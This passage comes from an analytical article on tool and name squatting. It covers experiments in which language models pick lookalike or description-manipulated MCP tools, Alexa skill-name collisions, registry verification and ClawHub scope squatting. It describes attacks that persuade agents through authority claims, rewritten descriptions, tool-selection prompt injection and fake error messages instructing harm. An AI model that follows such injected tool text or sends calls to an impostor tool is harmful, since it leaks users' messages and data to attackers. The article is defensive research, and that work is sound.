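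This gives little protection against squatting, because the publisher of a lookalike tool also writes its schema. But it may prevent some accidental mix-ups. Two honest providers who both call a tool `search` will often ask for different arguments, which a model can use to tell the tools apart.

The models also sometimes chose an untrusted tool with an incompatible schema. When that tool had the same name and claimed official approval, DeepSeek V3 chose it in 56% of trials and Qwen3.7 Max in 18%, even though it had no suitable arguments.

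In the last row, four of the five models chose the untrusted tool at least some of the time, even though its name was unrelated to the trusted tool's. It had an authority-enhanced description and a compatible schema. Strictly speaking, squatting requires a similar name, so hijacked tool selection is the better term for this case. A registry that checked only for similar names would not detect this kind of tool.

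The choice of unrelated name also affected the violation rate. Anbiaee and colleagues repeated this condition with five different names, and GPT-5.4's average violation rate was 24.8%, compared with 4% in the main experiment. One of the five names produced no violations. DeepSeek V3 averaged 69.6%. Five versions of the authority-enhanced description, by contrast, gave similar results, so the main findings don't depend on the wording of one sentence.

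### What a question to the user achieves

Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest violation rates, mainly because it asked for clarification. When the tools' names, descriptions and schemas all matched, it asked in 47 of 50 trials and chose the untrusted tool in the other three. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked in eight trials. None of the other three models asked in any of its 600 trials across the 12 conditions.

In this condition, Claude asked the user for clarification 94% of the time and so avoided the wrong call, but it never chose the legitimate tool. The experiment didn't test which tool users would then choose, and they may have little more information than the model had. If an application shows two tools with the same name and description, even a careful user could pick the wrong one. Asking helps if the application also shows which server each tool comes from and the user recognises the right server.

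Asking the user is still much better than silently choosing the wrong tool. The user learns that two tools are competing and can stop to investigate, whereas an Alexa user in the wrong skill might never find out. But someone has to be there to answer. An agent that works through a queue of jobs overnight will either stall or need a fallback rule, which brings back the risk of choosing the wrong tool.

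Claude also asked the user in 22% of trials where the untrusted tool had an identical name, a copied description and an incompatible schema, even though only the legitimate tool could do the job. When the untrusted server offered ten such tools instead of one, Claude asked every time. A squatter who can't capture a request from a cautious model may therefore still interrupt the work, and a user who sees the same question many times a day may stop reading it.

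Claims of authority raised Claude's violation rate from 6% to 26% when the name and schema already matched, but they barely changed the average across the five models.

### How far the experiment reaches

The zeros in the table are less certain than they look. Anbiaee and colleagues report 95% Wilson intervals, which estimate the range of true rates that fit an observed proportion and still work when that proportion is zero. For zero events in *n* trials, the upper limit simplifies to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), where *z* is 1.96. With 50 trials, this is 3.84/53.84, or about 7%, so a model with no violations could still choose the wrong provider in one request out of 14. The researchers repeated some conditions with five unrelated names, for a total of 250 trials per model. In those conditions, the upper limit for a result of zero is 1.5%.

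Even these limits are somewhat optimistic. The formula assumes independent trials, but the 50 trials consist of ten wordings repeated five times each. A model that answers one wording correctly will probably do so again, so these trials provide less information than 50 different wordings would have.

The larger uncertainty is whether the results apply to other tasks. The experiment used a single job in a mock environment, and the client could see only two tools in the main test. The legitimate tool had a generic name that no model was likely to associate with a well-known company. The models are also no longer the latest, and DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were already old when the paper appeared. The individual rates could be quite different for a bank's payment tool or a newer model. The gap between the third and fourth rows is stronger evidence, since the researchers changed only the schema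 and four of the five models responded strongly.

### Preferences without an attacker

Three models had violation rates of 1.00, meaning they chose the untrusted tool every time. This is odd because a model might be expected to choose each tool about half the time if the two look the same to it.

A model may pick the wrong provider's tool because of the order in which the tools are listed. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of tools that had the same function, description and arguments, with names that differed only in a final digit. GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool on the list in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, used the first in 76.7% and never used the second. Anbiaee and colleagues do not report the order in which their client listed the two tools. If the untrusted tool was always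 in the favoured position, some of the 0.78 reflects position. The model might then have chosen the legitimate tool in many of those trials if the order had been reversed, though users seldom know the order either.

Models also choose some tools more often than others when all the tools come from honest providers. For *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) assembled ten groups of five interchangeable tools from a commercial marketplace, for jobs such as weather forecasts and translation. They wrote 100 requests for each group and tested seven models. To separate the effect of the tool itself from the effect of its position in the list, they ran each request five times and rotated the list so that every tool came first once.

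Their bias score measures how far a model's choices are from an even split among the five tools. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between each tool's share of the choices and 20%, which equals the fraction of choices that would have to move to another tool to make the split even. A model that always picked the same tool would score ½ × (0.8 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.8, the maximum for five tools. The seven models scored between 0.25 and 0.37 for bias towards particular tools, and between 0.17 and 0.50 for bias towards particular positions. When no tool stood out, the models relied more on position.

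Five of the seven models, each from a different company, tended to favour the same tools. This may be the study's most important result for squatting, because it suggests that someone who learns what attracts one model also learns something about the others. Larger models were noticeably less biased than smaller ones, but none of the seven came close to an even split.

The best predictor of a tool's popularity was how closely its description matched the request in meaning, though this explained well under half of the variation. To test cause and effect, Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled parts of the tool definitions for two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-3.5. Scrambling the descriptions shifted the models' choices most reliably. Scrambling the names had smaller and less consistent effects, and scrambling only the text explaining the arguments had the smallest.

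That last result seems to contradict the two-server experiment, where the schema mattered, but the two studies changed different things. Blankenstein and colleagues garbled the explanation of each argument but left the tool usable, since a model can often guess what an argument called "destination" is for without an explanation. Anbiaee and colleagues replaced the arguments with ones unrelated to the task, so the model no longer had the arguments it needed.

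Familiarity from training also affects which tool a model picks. Blankenstein and colleagues continued training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million tokens of text filled with details of one language-detection tool. The tool's share of choices within its group rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. A well-known provider may gain a similar advantage without trying. It is unclear whether this protects the provider, since a lookalike with the same name might benefit too.

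### Descriptions that attract calls

Providers and squatters both have a commercial reason to write descriptions that make models more likely to choose their tools. Faghih and colleagues tested how models choose between two tools that are identical except for the description, which was edited in one of them to add claims or examples. They ran each of 258 test cases with the tools in both orders, so that position could not explain the result. With the most effective combinations of edits, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the edited tool more than ten times as often as the original.

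Across ten models, the advantage was smaller but still about three to one. The tool with combined edits received correct calls in 56.3% of cases and the original in 18.3%. The effects of the edits varied by model, and some that clearly worked on GPT-4.1 had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

In the marketplace data, however, Blankenstein and colleagues found that promotional wording had little consistent influence, probably because real tools differ in many ways at once and such wording matters less when one description fits the request better. Faghih and colleagues had removed all those other differences, as a squatter does by copying a legitimate tool. Their experiment is therefore a better guide to squatting than the marketplace study, which is more useful for understanding ordinary competition.

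Other researchers used software to rewrite tool descriptions so that models would choose those tools more often. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used groups of five equivalent tools, so an even split would give each one 20% of the selections. *Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated agents in ten kinds of work, including IT operations and portfolio management. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) offered models 10 to 20 tools at a time, some of them collected from real MCP platforms. *A2M* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had the largest collection, with 527 tools on 70 servers and 95 realistic tasks.

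| Study | Models | How often models used the promoted tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sneh and colleagues | 6 | 34.0% to 81.6%, up from about 20% |
| Mo and colleagues | 4 | 81% to 95% |
| Dai and colleagues | 5 | up to 88.65% on the model used for tuning; 81.91% on average on four others |
| Li and colleagues | 5 | 93.6% on the model used for tuning; 63.6% on average on four others |

These figures can't be ranked because the tests differ in difficulty. Dai and colleagues also tried the method of Mo and colleagues in their own setting, where it succeeded 52–73% of the time on the model they used for tuning. Sneh and colleagues report the best result from several rounds of rewriting, which somewhat inflates their figures. Li and colleagues counted a success whenever the agent called the planted tool at any point in a task. In at least their cost measurements, that tool had replaced a legitimate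 one, so the agent did not have to choose between the two.

In the *ToolTweak* study, self-praise with the same wording for every tool did better than the tailored rewriting on five of the six models. It brought one of them, Grok 3 Mini, to 89.5%. This suggests that an honest provider's enthusiastic marketing copy could distort an agent's choices.

The results from Dai and colleagues matter most for current agents because they include fairly recent models, and the tuning did not involve four of the five models. GPT-5 chose the promoted tool up to 92.13% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B, from a later generation than the Qwen model in the two-server experiment, chose it 75.18% of the time. Being newer therefore does not make a model safe, although one small model is little evidence about the strongest ones.

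More competition lowered the attack's success rate only slightly, from about 88% with 10 tools to 80% with 20. Even with three legitimate tools that could do the job, the models chose the promoted tool 75.88% of the time. Even without an attack, the models' accuracy in choosing the right tool fell from 81.7% with 10 tools to 62.5% with 40.

When an agent has access to hundreds of tools, a separate program called a retriever often shortlists those that seem relevant before the model chooses. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) presents ToolHijacker, an attack that accounts for this step, and tests it on eight language models and four retrievers. When Dai and colleagues ran ToolHijacker on models it had not been tuned for, it succeeded 67.73% of the time on average. However, its descriptions looked odd to people. Participants ranked six descriptions from most suspicious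 (1) to least suspicious (6), and ToolHijacker's averaged 2.68. The descriptions by Dai and colleagues averaged 4.00, almost the same as the honest one at 4.03. Users who see a tool's description before each call would therefore have a fair chance of noticing ToolHijacker but very little chance of noticing the attack by Dai and colleagues.

### Being chosen and doing harm

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested both names and descriptions, with ten models and working tools. Some malicious tools had a name close to a legitimate tool's, and others had a promotional description. Once called, both kinds returned a fake error message with instructions for the agent to do something harmful. The attacks with lookalike names succeeded in 14.62% of cases on average, the lowest rate among the benchmark's 12 attack types, and those with promotional descriptions succeeded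 in 30.38%. Since the fake error step was the same for both, the gap suggests that promotional descriptions led to more calls than lookalike names did, which agrees with the other studies.

Both figures measure how often the agent chose the tool and then obeyed the error message, not how often it chose the tool. GPT-5 scored 0% for lookalike names and 1.25% for promotional descriptions followed by the fake error, but 86.25% when the promoted tool merely asked for information it did not need. GPT-5 evidently chose promoted tools often and ignored the fake errors, so its 0% for lookalike names may not show whether it chose the lookalikes.

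Li and colleagues also found that GPT-5 called their planted tool in 65–76% of tasks, depending on the type of attack, but never leaked information or altered files because of the tool's output. The output did derail the agent's reasoning in 22% of the relevant tasks.

Resistance at this later stage is valuable, but it comes after the misbinding. By the time a server returns a suspicious message, the client has already sent it the call's arguments, which are a city name for a weather tool but the whole message and the recipient's address for an email tool. A squatter who wants only this information doesn't need to manipulate the agent further, and can perform the requested task correctly so that nobody notices.

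### A fixed rule and a judgement of fit

Under the longest-match rule on Alexa and Google Assistant, anyone with the transcript and the list of registered names could predict which skill would open. The result stayed the same until somebody registered a longer name that matched. This predictability helped squatters choose names, but a store could also have used it to check in advance whether a proposed name would take requests from an existing skill.

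Nobody can do the same calculation for a language model. The outcome depends on which model the application uses, the order of the list and the other tools present. In one condition of the two-server experiment, with an identical name and a compatible schema but an unrelated description, raising the number of untrusted tools from one to ten increased Qwen3.7 Max's violation rate from 40% to 100% but reduced DeepSeek V3's from 28% to zero. The model can also change without notice. Blankenstein and colleagues had to repeat their DeepSeek tests because the company had replaced the model behind the same service during the study, and the tool choices had changed.

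This unpredictability is a bigger problem for defenders than for squatters. Providers and registries want to be sure that requests will reach the right tool, but tests on today's models can't guarantee how next month's will choose. A squatter needs only a good success rate, and descriptions tuned on one model worked on others most of the time.

A model has an advantage over the longest-match rule because it can notice when two tools are equally plausible and ask the user to choose. The rule picks a winner whenever a name fits, even if another skill is just as plausible. Claude Sonnet 5 usually asked, but three of the five models never did, so an application can't count on the model to ask. The application's own software could require the user to choose whenever two connected tools look nearly the same, but the answer would be worth little unless the software also showed a verified provider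 for each tool.

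## Duplicate names, ranking and proof of who published a tool

Neither Alexa nor MCP prevents different providers from publishing under the same name, so a name isn't enough to identify the provider. When several providers share a name, something else has to determine which one gets the request, and users need another way to find out who published each tool or skill.

### Eighty-one skills called "space facts"

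Amazon did not require invocation names to be unique, while Google required them to sound different from one another. In Amazon's US store, Lentzsch and colleagues found 9,948 voice skills that shared an invocation name with at least one other skill, about 17% of the 58,725 skills there. Across all seven national stores, they counted 36,055 skills with a unique name. The US figures alone imply 48,777, so for the seven-store count they presumably treated a name as shared if skills in different countries used it.

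The most striking example is "space facts", the invocation name of 81 skills. The name is an obvious choice for a skill that recites facts about space, so most of the developers probably weren't copying anyone. But a new user who has heard good things about one of these skills can't ask for it by name, because Alexa chooses which of the 81 to open. Yet when a request matched no invocation name, Alexa offered a list of likely skills.

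Amazon gave its own skills priority over third-party skills, but it did not publish the rule for choosing among third-party skills with the same name.

### How Alexa chose

Lentzsch and colleagues tried to infer how Alexa chooses between skills with the same name by observing which one it opened. They looked for names shared by exactly two skills, each from a different developer. A text-to-speech program spoke the name to an Echo, and the researchers checked in the Alexa app which skill had opened. They tested each name three times, each time with a new account that had no history, and counted a pair only if the same skill opened every time. The tests covered 232 names.

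For each attribute, such as the number of ratings, the researchers tested randomly chosen pairs of skills that differed in that attribute until they had 50 usable results, though one comparison had only 29 suitable pairs. They estimated a skill's age from the date of its icon, which developers seldom change. The last column of the table can be calculated from the published odds ratios because exactly one skill in each pair opened.

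| How the two skills differed | Pairs | Odds ratio | How the pairs split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of ratings | 50 | 16 | 40 to 10 in favour of more ratings |
| Average rating | 50 | 5.44 | 35 to 15 in favour of the higher average |
| Age | 50 | 0.85 | 26 to 24 |
| Content warning | 50 | 1.38 | 27 to 23 |
| Average rating, with equal numbers of ratings | 29 | 3.61 | 19 to 10 in favour of the higher average |
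| Age, with equal numbers of ratings | 50 | 1.62 | 28 to 22 |
| Content warning, with equal numbers of ratings | 50 | 1.17 | 26 to 24 |

The skill with more ratings opened in 40 of the 50 pairs, four times as often as the other skill, which opened in ten. Lentzsch and colleagues describe it as 16 times more likely to open, but 16 is the odds ratio. The odds of opening were 40 to 10, or 4, for the skill with more ratings and 10 to 40, or ¼, for the other, and 4 divided by ¼ is 16.

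That is still a strong pattern. If Alexa had chosen at random, a split as uneven as 40 to 10 would occur about once in 40,000 experiments. The evidence that average ratings matter separately is much weaker. Lentzsch and colleagues report the 19-to-10 split as statistically significant, but their test treats the two skills in a pair as independent, although Alexa opens exactly one of them. If each pair is counted once, like a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 14% of the time.

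### Ratings as cause or effect

The pattern doesn't show that Alexa used ratings to choose skills. When Alexa opens a skill for the first time, the skill appears in the user's phone app, where it is easy to rate. If Alexa favoured a skill for an unrelated reason, that skill would collect more ratings because more people used it.

To separate the two explanations, Lentzsch and colleagues published two fact-telling skills with the same invocation name, which no other skill in the US store used. For about ten days only the first was available, and it opened on all three test accounts. Then they published the second, which began by asking which country the user lived in. On three new accounts, Alexa opened the second skill every time.

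The researchers then asked 12 volunteers to rate and review the first skill. The skills in the pairs they had tested typically differed by about three ratings, so 12 should have been enough if the number of ratings determined which skill Alexa opened. When they tested again two weeks later, Alexa still opened the second skill.

This is good evidence that the skill with more ratings doesn't always open, but the 50 pairs had already shown that, since the skill with fewer ratings opened in ten of them. It is weaker evidence that ratings have no influence, because there was only one pair and the volunteers gave middling scores of two to four stars out of five.

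The more worrying result for squatting is that a newer skill with no ratings took over a name on every account tested, and it was the newer skill that asked for personal information. This may have been luck, since newer skills had no general advantage in the 50 pairs, but the provider of the first skill could not have prevented it.

In *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020), Cheng, Wilson and colleagues ran automated tests of Alexa's skill discovery and concluded that an attacker could potentially use fake reviews and ratings to bring a malicious skill to more users. Lentzsch and colleagues, by contrast, thought an attacker couldn't manipulate Alexa's choice of skill without knowing what other factors Amazon used.

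The volunteer experiment slightly favours Lentzsch and colleagues when the user says a skill's exact name. Cheng and colleagues are more likely to be right about requests that name no skill, because Amazon had said that the model handling those requests took ratings and reviews as input. In either case, the owner of a shared name could not reliably keep it.

### Well-known companies as developers

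A user who opened the store page could see the developer's name. To test whether that name reliably identified the publisher, Lentzsch and colleagues created new developer accounts under the names of well-known companies and submitted a skill from each. Amazon published skills under "Microsoft", "Samsung", "Ring" and "Withings", but flagged "Philips" as a possible trademark infringement.

On one page for the researchers' "Ring" skill, Amazon turned the developer's name into a link to the real products of Ring, the video doorbell maker Amazon owns. A user who followed the link to check the publisher would have been reassured. This matters most for skills that ask users to link an account, since a user who trusts the developer's name may enter a password.

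Lentzsch and colleagues attribute the mixed results to manual review, in which one employee noticed a problem that others had missed. Their explanation is plausible, although they couldn't see the review. Amazon's policy already barred invocation names that infringed a brand, but the company apparently didn't require a developer calling itself Samsung to show any connection with Samsung.

Such a step would have helped only people who looked at the store page, which auto-enabling let users skip.

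### Tool names in MCP

The MCP specification recommends, but does not require, that tool names be unique within a single server, both in the November 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and in the current draft. Duplicates are expected across servers. The draft advises applications that combine several servers to tell such tools apart, for example by prefixing each tool's name with a server label.

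A label that the user's application assigns is safer than the name a server sends when it connects. The draft warns applications not to rely on that name because two servers can send the same one. If a user has labelled two connected servers "work" and "home", neither server can take the other's label.

The specification also recommends limiting tool names to unaccented Latin letters, digits and three punctuation marks. Software that enforces this rules out lookalike characters from other alphabets. But names are case-sensitive, so two names that differ only in capitalization count as different tools.

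These rules prevent technical collisions between names. They don't identify the organisation that runs a server, which is a job for the registry.

### What the official registry verifies

Every server name in the official MCP registry has two parts separated by a slash. In `io.github.alice/weather-server`, the part before the slash is the namespace, which belongs to the GitHub account `alice`. According to Model Context Protocol's guide for publishers, Alice has to log in through GitHub before she can publish under that namespace.

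A company can instead publish under its internet domain written backwards, so the owner of `example.com` uses `com.example`. To prove it controls the domain, the company creates a pair of cryptographic keys and puts the public key in the domain's DNS records (the settings that direct its traffic) or in a file on its website. It then signs its login with the private key, and the registry checks the signature against the public key. An outsider can't pass this check without the private key or control of the domain.

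Only an owner of a GitHub organisation can now publish servers under its name. Ordinary membership used to be enough, so a junior contributor could have published a new server or overwritten an existing one.

The MCP registry's namespace check is an improvement on Alexa's developer names. The researchers who published as Samsung only had to type the word into a form, whereas a publisher in the registry must control Samsung's domain to use the matching namespace. The check is also automatic, so it doesn't depend on which employee handles the submission.

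The registry verifies that the publisher controlled a particular account or domain, but not that it belongs to the company a user has in mind. Anyone can open a GitHub account, and the publisher freely chooses the part of the name after the slash. A user still has to know that a company's real servers are under `com.example` and not under a personal account with a plausible server name.

Users also can't tell much from the verified name about what they will connect to. The registry once required a remote server's address to match its namespace, but Model Context Protocol removed this check in November 2025. The check would have made it harder for a company to run its server on a hosting firm's domain, which it may have good reasons to do. But without the check, a verified company name can lead to an address that the company's customers have never seen.

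The registry also doesn't examine code. According to Model Context Protocol's overview of the registry, the package stores that hold the code and the marketplaces that copy the registry's entries are responsible for security scanning. Under the project's moderation policy, users should expect little or no moderation. The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but keep servers that do the same thing as others. Impersonation is not a separate ground for removal, although a case might count as spam or break the law.

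The checks themselves have had flaws. *CVE-2026-45781 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw that let publishers attach their own verified name to software packages they did not control. Version 1.7.9 of the registry software fixed it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44428* (2026) describes another that could have let an attacker publish or change servers under someone else's GitHub name. Neither entry reports that anyone used the flaw. Both are ordinary software bugs and don't discredit the idea of verified namespaces, but a user who relied on the name alone would have had no warning of either.

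Users also may not see the verified name. The registry's maintainers intend it mainly for marketplaces, which copy its entries and choose how to display them. If a marketplace shows only the part after the slash, or a friendlier title, it leaves out the part that the registry checked.

### Scope squatting on ClawHub

In June 2026, researchers at Manifold Security found publishers using official-looking names for plugins on ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent. Plugins are packages of code that extend an agent, and ClawHub lists them separately from agent skills.

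Many plugin names begin with a scope, a prefix such as `@openclaw/` that stands for the publisher. The convention comes from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, where only authorised members of an organisation can publish under its scope. Programmers have therefore learned to read the prefix as a sign of who published the package.

*Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that 557 of ClawHub's 1,508 catalogued plugins had a scope. Of these, 23 used `@openclaw/` or `@clawhub/`, the scopes of the agent project and the registry, but belonged to unrelated accounts. One was named `@openclaw/security-gate`, which sounds like an official safety feature.

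Under ClawHub's documented rules, a scope should match the account that publishes under it. But according to Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps*, the registry had not reserved the official scopes for their owners for packages already published. A programmer who knew npm or had read ClawHub's rules would therefore have wrongly concluded from these names that the scopes' owners had published the packages.

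The researchers read the code of all 23 plugins and found nothing malicious. Some publishers may have used the prefix to mean "for OpenClaw", not "by OpenClaw". But several plugins could do a lot of damage if an attacker controlled them. According to HEAL Security's account, their capabilities included making payments without supervision and exporting an agent's configuration. A later update to any of these plugins would have reached users who believed they had installed official software.

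Manifold Security reported the problem on June 17, and ClawHub had removed the plugins from public view by June 19, according to VPN Central's *23 ClawHub Plugins Used Official-Looking Scopes to Impersonate Trusted OpenClaw Tools*. Hiding a plugin keeps new users from finding it but does not affect copies that people have already installed.

ClawHub also added a procedure for disputes. Under OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims*, someone who believes a name rightfully belongs to them can file a public request. Useful evidence includes a project's GitHub history, proof of control over a domain, and ownership of the same name on npm. Staff can then reserve or transfer the name, rename or hide the listing, ask for more proof, or refuse. They also consider how people already use the name, so even a well-documented claim may fail.

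The dispute procedure covers cases that an automatic check can't settle. Two projects may share a name in good faith, or a company may rename a product and find the new name taken. But the rightful owner has to notice the problem first, and a small provider that has never heard of ClawHub won't file a claim there. The MCP registry requires proof before publication, which protects such a provider's domain name even if the provider never visits the registry.

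ClawHub's pages now show the publisher fairly clearly. In September 2026, the page for *RADAAR*, a social media management tool, showed the owner's account beside the product name and an installation command that included the scope. But the provider's own instructions further down the page gave a different command with only the short name `radaar`. Users who copy that command from elsewhere see neither the publisher's account nor the scope.

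### Downloads, stars and search position

Few people investigate the publisher of every tool. Most people probably look at popularity and which tools are listed first, signals that are about as unreliable as Alexa's ratings.

Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a flaw that let any attacker move a skill to first place on ClawHub. Rankiteo's *OpenClaw* dates the discovery to March 2026 and faults ClawHub for relying too heavily on download counts as a sign of trust. OpenClaw's security team fixed the flaw within 24 hours. Even an accurate download count measures only how often people or programs fetched a skill, not whether anyone examined it or was happy with it.

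Stars and comments take a little more effort, but most skills on ClawHub have neither. Alexa skills also had few ratings, with a median of four per skill in the tests by Lentzsch and colleagues. With numbers this small, a few of a developer's friends can make a skill look better established than most of its competitors.

All these signals also tend to reinforce themselves. A skill at the top of a list gets more downloads, which help keep it there, just as an Alexa skill that opened by default had more chances to collect ratings. An early lead can therefore long outlast its original cause. This protects a well-known provider from newcomers, but it would also protect a squatter who gained the lead first.

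A tool's position in search results depends partly on how its provider describes it. ClawHub describes itself as having "vector search", which converts texts into lists of numbers representing their meaning and returns the entries closest to the query. A tool whose description resembles what people ask for will therefore tend to rank higher. Language models also tend to choose tools whose descriptions resemble the request, so the same description can improve both a tool's search ranking and its chance of being chosen by the model.

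On Alexa, whatever popularity signals Amazon used affected which skill was chosen for each request. For most agents, downloads and stars matter only when someone decides which tools to install, because the model's input doesn't normally include them.

### Verified publishers and persuasive descriptions

Anbiaee and colleagues put the difficulty in formal terms. They write the visible attributes of a tool *t* as

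attr(*t*) = {*n*(*t*), *d*(*t*), *σ*(*t*), *m*(*t*)},

where *n* is the name, *d* the description, *σ* the input schema and *m* any other metadata. If a squatter copies all four exactly, the two tools are identical as far as the model can see, and no model, however capable, can reliably pick the right one from these attributes. Anbiaee and colleagues therefore add a fifth attribute, *p*(*t*), for the verified identity of the provider.

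The application usually has the information to supply this, because any client must identify the server behind a tool to send it a call. In their experiment, two tools could have the same displayed name, so the researchers relied on the client's log, which recorded the server behind every call. But there is no link from the server to a verified publisher, or from the publisher to the user's request.

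One way to use *p*(*t*) is to show it to the model along with the description. This would help if the model already has information identifying the provider the user wants. But the model's choice would still also depend on everything else in its input, including any claims in the description. Three of the five models in the experiment chose an exact copy even when the request stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider.

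The application can also check who provides each tool. If a user asks for a particular bank, the application can remove every tool that doesn't come from that bank's verified domain before passing the list to the model, so a squatter's description has no effect. Cryptographic signatures could extend this check to the tool definitions. This would nearly solve the problem for requests that name a provider, if the application has the correct domain for that provider.

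Controlled namespaces help much less when the request names no provider. In the experiment, one tool with an unrelated name attracted calls by claiming official approval. The publisher of such a tool could have a valid namespace without impersonating anyone.

The registry would at least record correctly which account had published the tool, which would help an investigator afterwards. To prevent calls to the wrong tool, somebody has to decide in advance which providers may handle which kinds of request, as a company does when it approves one email service for all its staff. Without that decision, Alexa would still have had to pick one of the 81 developers behind "space facts", even if Amazon had confirmed the identity of every one.

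## What review before publication catches

Amazon and Google reviewed voice skills before publishing them, in a step called certification. This is a good time to stop a lookalike skill because no user has reached it yet. Researchers have tested these reviews by submitting skills that should have failed. Agent registries vary much more in what they check, and some check only the publisher's identity.

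### 615 skills that broke the rules

Between April 2019 and July 2020, Cheng and colleagues submitted 234 voice skills to Amazon and 381 to Google. They designed each one to break one of 55 published policies on content or privacy, for example by advertising a product or asking a child for personal information. Five security researchers confirmed the violations.

The skills were simple, and the researchers made many of the violations easy to find. Some skills recited a fact and closed. Others told a story but asked for personal information in their opening sentence. The researchers put a warning before the most offensive material and removed the violation once a skill had passed review.

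Amazon certified all 234 skills, 193 of them on the first submission. Of the 41 it initially rejected, 38 passed on the second attempt and three after further attempts. Google certified 148 of 381 and never accepted the rest.

The 100% figure for Amazon therefore assumes that developers kept resubmitting after a rejection. A developer who gave up after one rejection would have succeeded about 82% of the time. The review caught even fewer violations than that implies, since nine of the 41 rejections were about the user interface instead.

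Results for individual policies show what Google's reviewers were good at:

| Policy the skill broke | Certified by Amazon | Certified by Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any policy, general skills | 115 of 115 | 104 of 201 (52%) |
| Any policy, children's skills | 119 of 119 | 44 of 180 (24%) |
| Unsuitable content in children's skills | 5 of 5 | 0 of 24 |
| Collecting personal information from children | 7 of 7 | 5 of 25 |
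| Collecting health information | 4 of 4 | 0 of 12 |
| False or misleading medical claims | 5 of 5 | 12 of 13 |
| Trademarks and brands | 5 of 5 | 2 of 10 |

Google rejected every skill that asked about the user's health but accepted nearly all of those that made false medical claims. A reviewer can recognise a health question by hearing it but needs outside knowledge to spot a false claim. Spotting a lookalike skill also takes outside knowledge, because the skill may work without fault and the reviewer has to know that another provider already uses its name.

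Google's review may also have been weaker than its rejections suggest. It rejected some submissions for looking like unfinished tests, probably because of the researchers' spoken warnings. Amazon never rejected a skill over these warnings, even when the written description included them.

### Why the violations got through

Neither company disclosed how its review worked, so Cheng and colleagues used the feedback they received to infer why skills that broke policy had passed. They concluded that reviewers usually tried only a few spoken exchanges with each skill. That can't be the whole explanation, since some skills passed even though their first reply broke a policy.

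Reviewers were also inconsistent. Amazon rejected a skill called "Surprising Art facts" for containing hate speech. When the researchers resubmitted it, Amazon objected that children's skills may not contain such material. It accepted the third submission, which had the same offensive content. Google also rejected one skill and then certified an identical copy.

Amazon also did not seem to connect one submission with another. The researchers once submitted 20 skills from a single account within ten minutes. Each skill broke a different policy, and Amazon approved all of them the same day.

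Amazon relied heavily on what developers said about their own skills. Each developer filled in a form about privacy and compliance, and a skill usually passed if the developer declared no problem. One children's skill was declared not to collect personal information, but it asked for the child's full name. Amazon certified it even though the researchers' database showed that a human or automated reviewer at Amazon had entered full names during the review.

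The last cause is that a voice skill's code normally runs on the developer's server, where reviewers can't read it. This explanation is less convincing for the experiment, because Amazon hosted the code for 203 of the 234 Alexa skills. Amazon may have lacked permission to read that code, but it could have made permission a condition of publication, as Cheng and colleagues suggest.

They suspect that both companies, especially Amazon, put the number of skills in their stores ahead of quality. Both rewarded developers for producing more skills. Google limited each account to 12 projects unless the developer asked for more, while Amazon set no limit. If this guess about their motives is right, Amazon had little reason to slow down its reviews.

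### What users expected

Cheng and colleagues also surveyed 101 Alexa users and 102 Google Assistant users in the United States, recruited and paid through an online task site. When asked whether they trusted the company to detect inappropriate content, 71% of the Alexa users and 90% of the Google users answered "definitely" or "probably". More than nine in ten in each group thought the companies should reject malicious skills before publication rather than afterwards.

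The researchers call this trust misplaced, which seems fair for Alexa. Google's users were more trusting, and Google did stop more of the test skills, but not enough to justify that trust. The question was about inappropriate content, so the answers don't show whether people also expected Amazon to keep out imitators.

Trust in the review matters because many people do little checking of their own. About 42% of the Alexa users said they enabled new skills by voice, so they didn't see the store page first. Among the 36 Alexa users with children under 13, only a third extensively tested children's skills at least half the time before enabling them.

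About 70% of each group said they would leave a negative review if they encountered something inappropriate. Such reviews could help a store find bad skills that its own reviewers missed. They are less useful against a lookalike, because users may complain about the wrong skill, as the Phish fan did.

### Phitbit

Cheng and colleagues tested rules on content and privacy, so their experiment doesn't show how often Amazon or Google would have stopped a squatted name. The closest test was of the trademark policy, which they broke by using companies' logos as icons. That violation doesn't require a confusing name, and a squatted skill can have an acceptable icon.

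*SkillFence* provides the direct evidence. Its researchers submitted a skill called Phitbit, which sounds the same as Fitbit, a popular fitness skill that handles sensitive information. Amazon's guidelines prohibited invocation names that sounded like another skill's. The reviewers stopped the researchers from copying Fitbit's graphics but allowed links to Fitbit's own login service, privacy policy and developer site. Amazon certified the skill after several submissions, but the researchers never published it.

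During one of these submissions, the reviewers' command opened the real Fitbit skill, so they reported that Phitbit didn't work. This was the confusion that the guideline was meant to prevent, but they treated it as a technical fault in the new skill. On a later submission, the command opened Phitbit.

Phitbit alone isn't enough to estimate how often review fails, but it wasn't an isolated lapse. Amazon had also certified the four sleep-sound lookalikes that Zhang and colleagues published for their earlier study.

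The causes that Cheng and colleagues identified only partly explain this failure. Reviewers can notice that "phit bit" sounds like "Fitbit" without the developer's code or a long conversation, because the new name is on the submission form and the old one is in the store. A program could compare the two names before anyone reviews the skill.

The harder problem is deciding who is entitled to a name. Google required every name to sound different, but a similarity check protects whoever registers first, who may be the squatter. According to *SkillFence*, outsiders registered phrases that overlapped heavily with the names of companies such as Lyft and Papa John's, and the companies could then no longer use those phrases.

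### Later studies of Amazon's review

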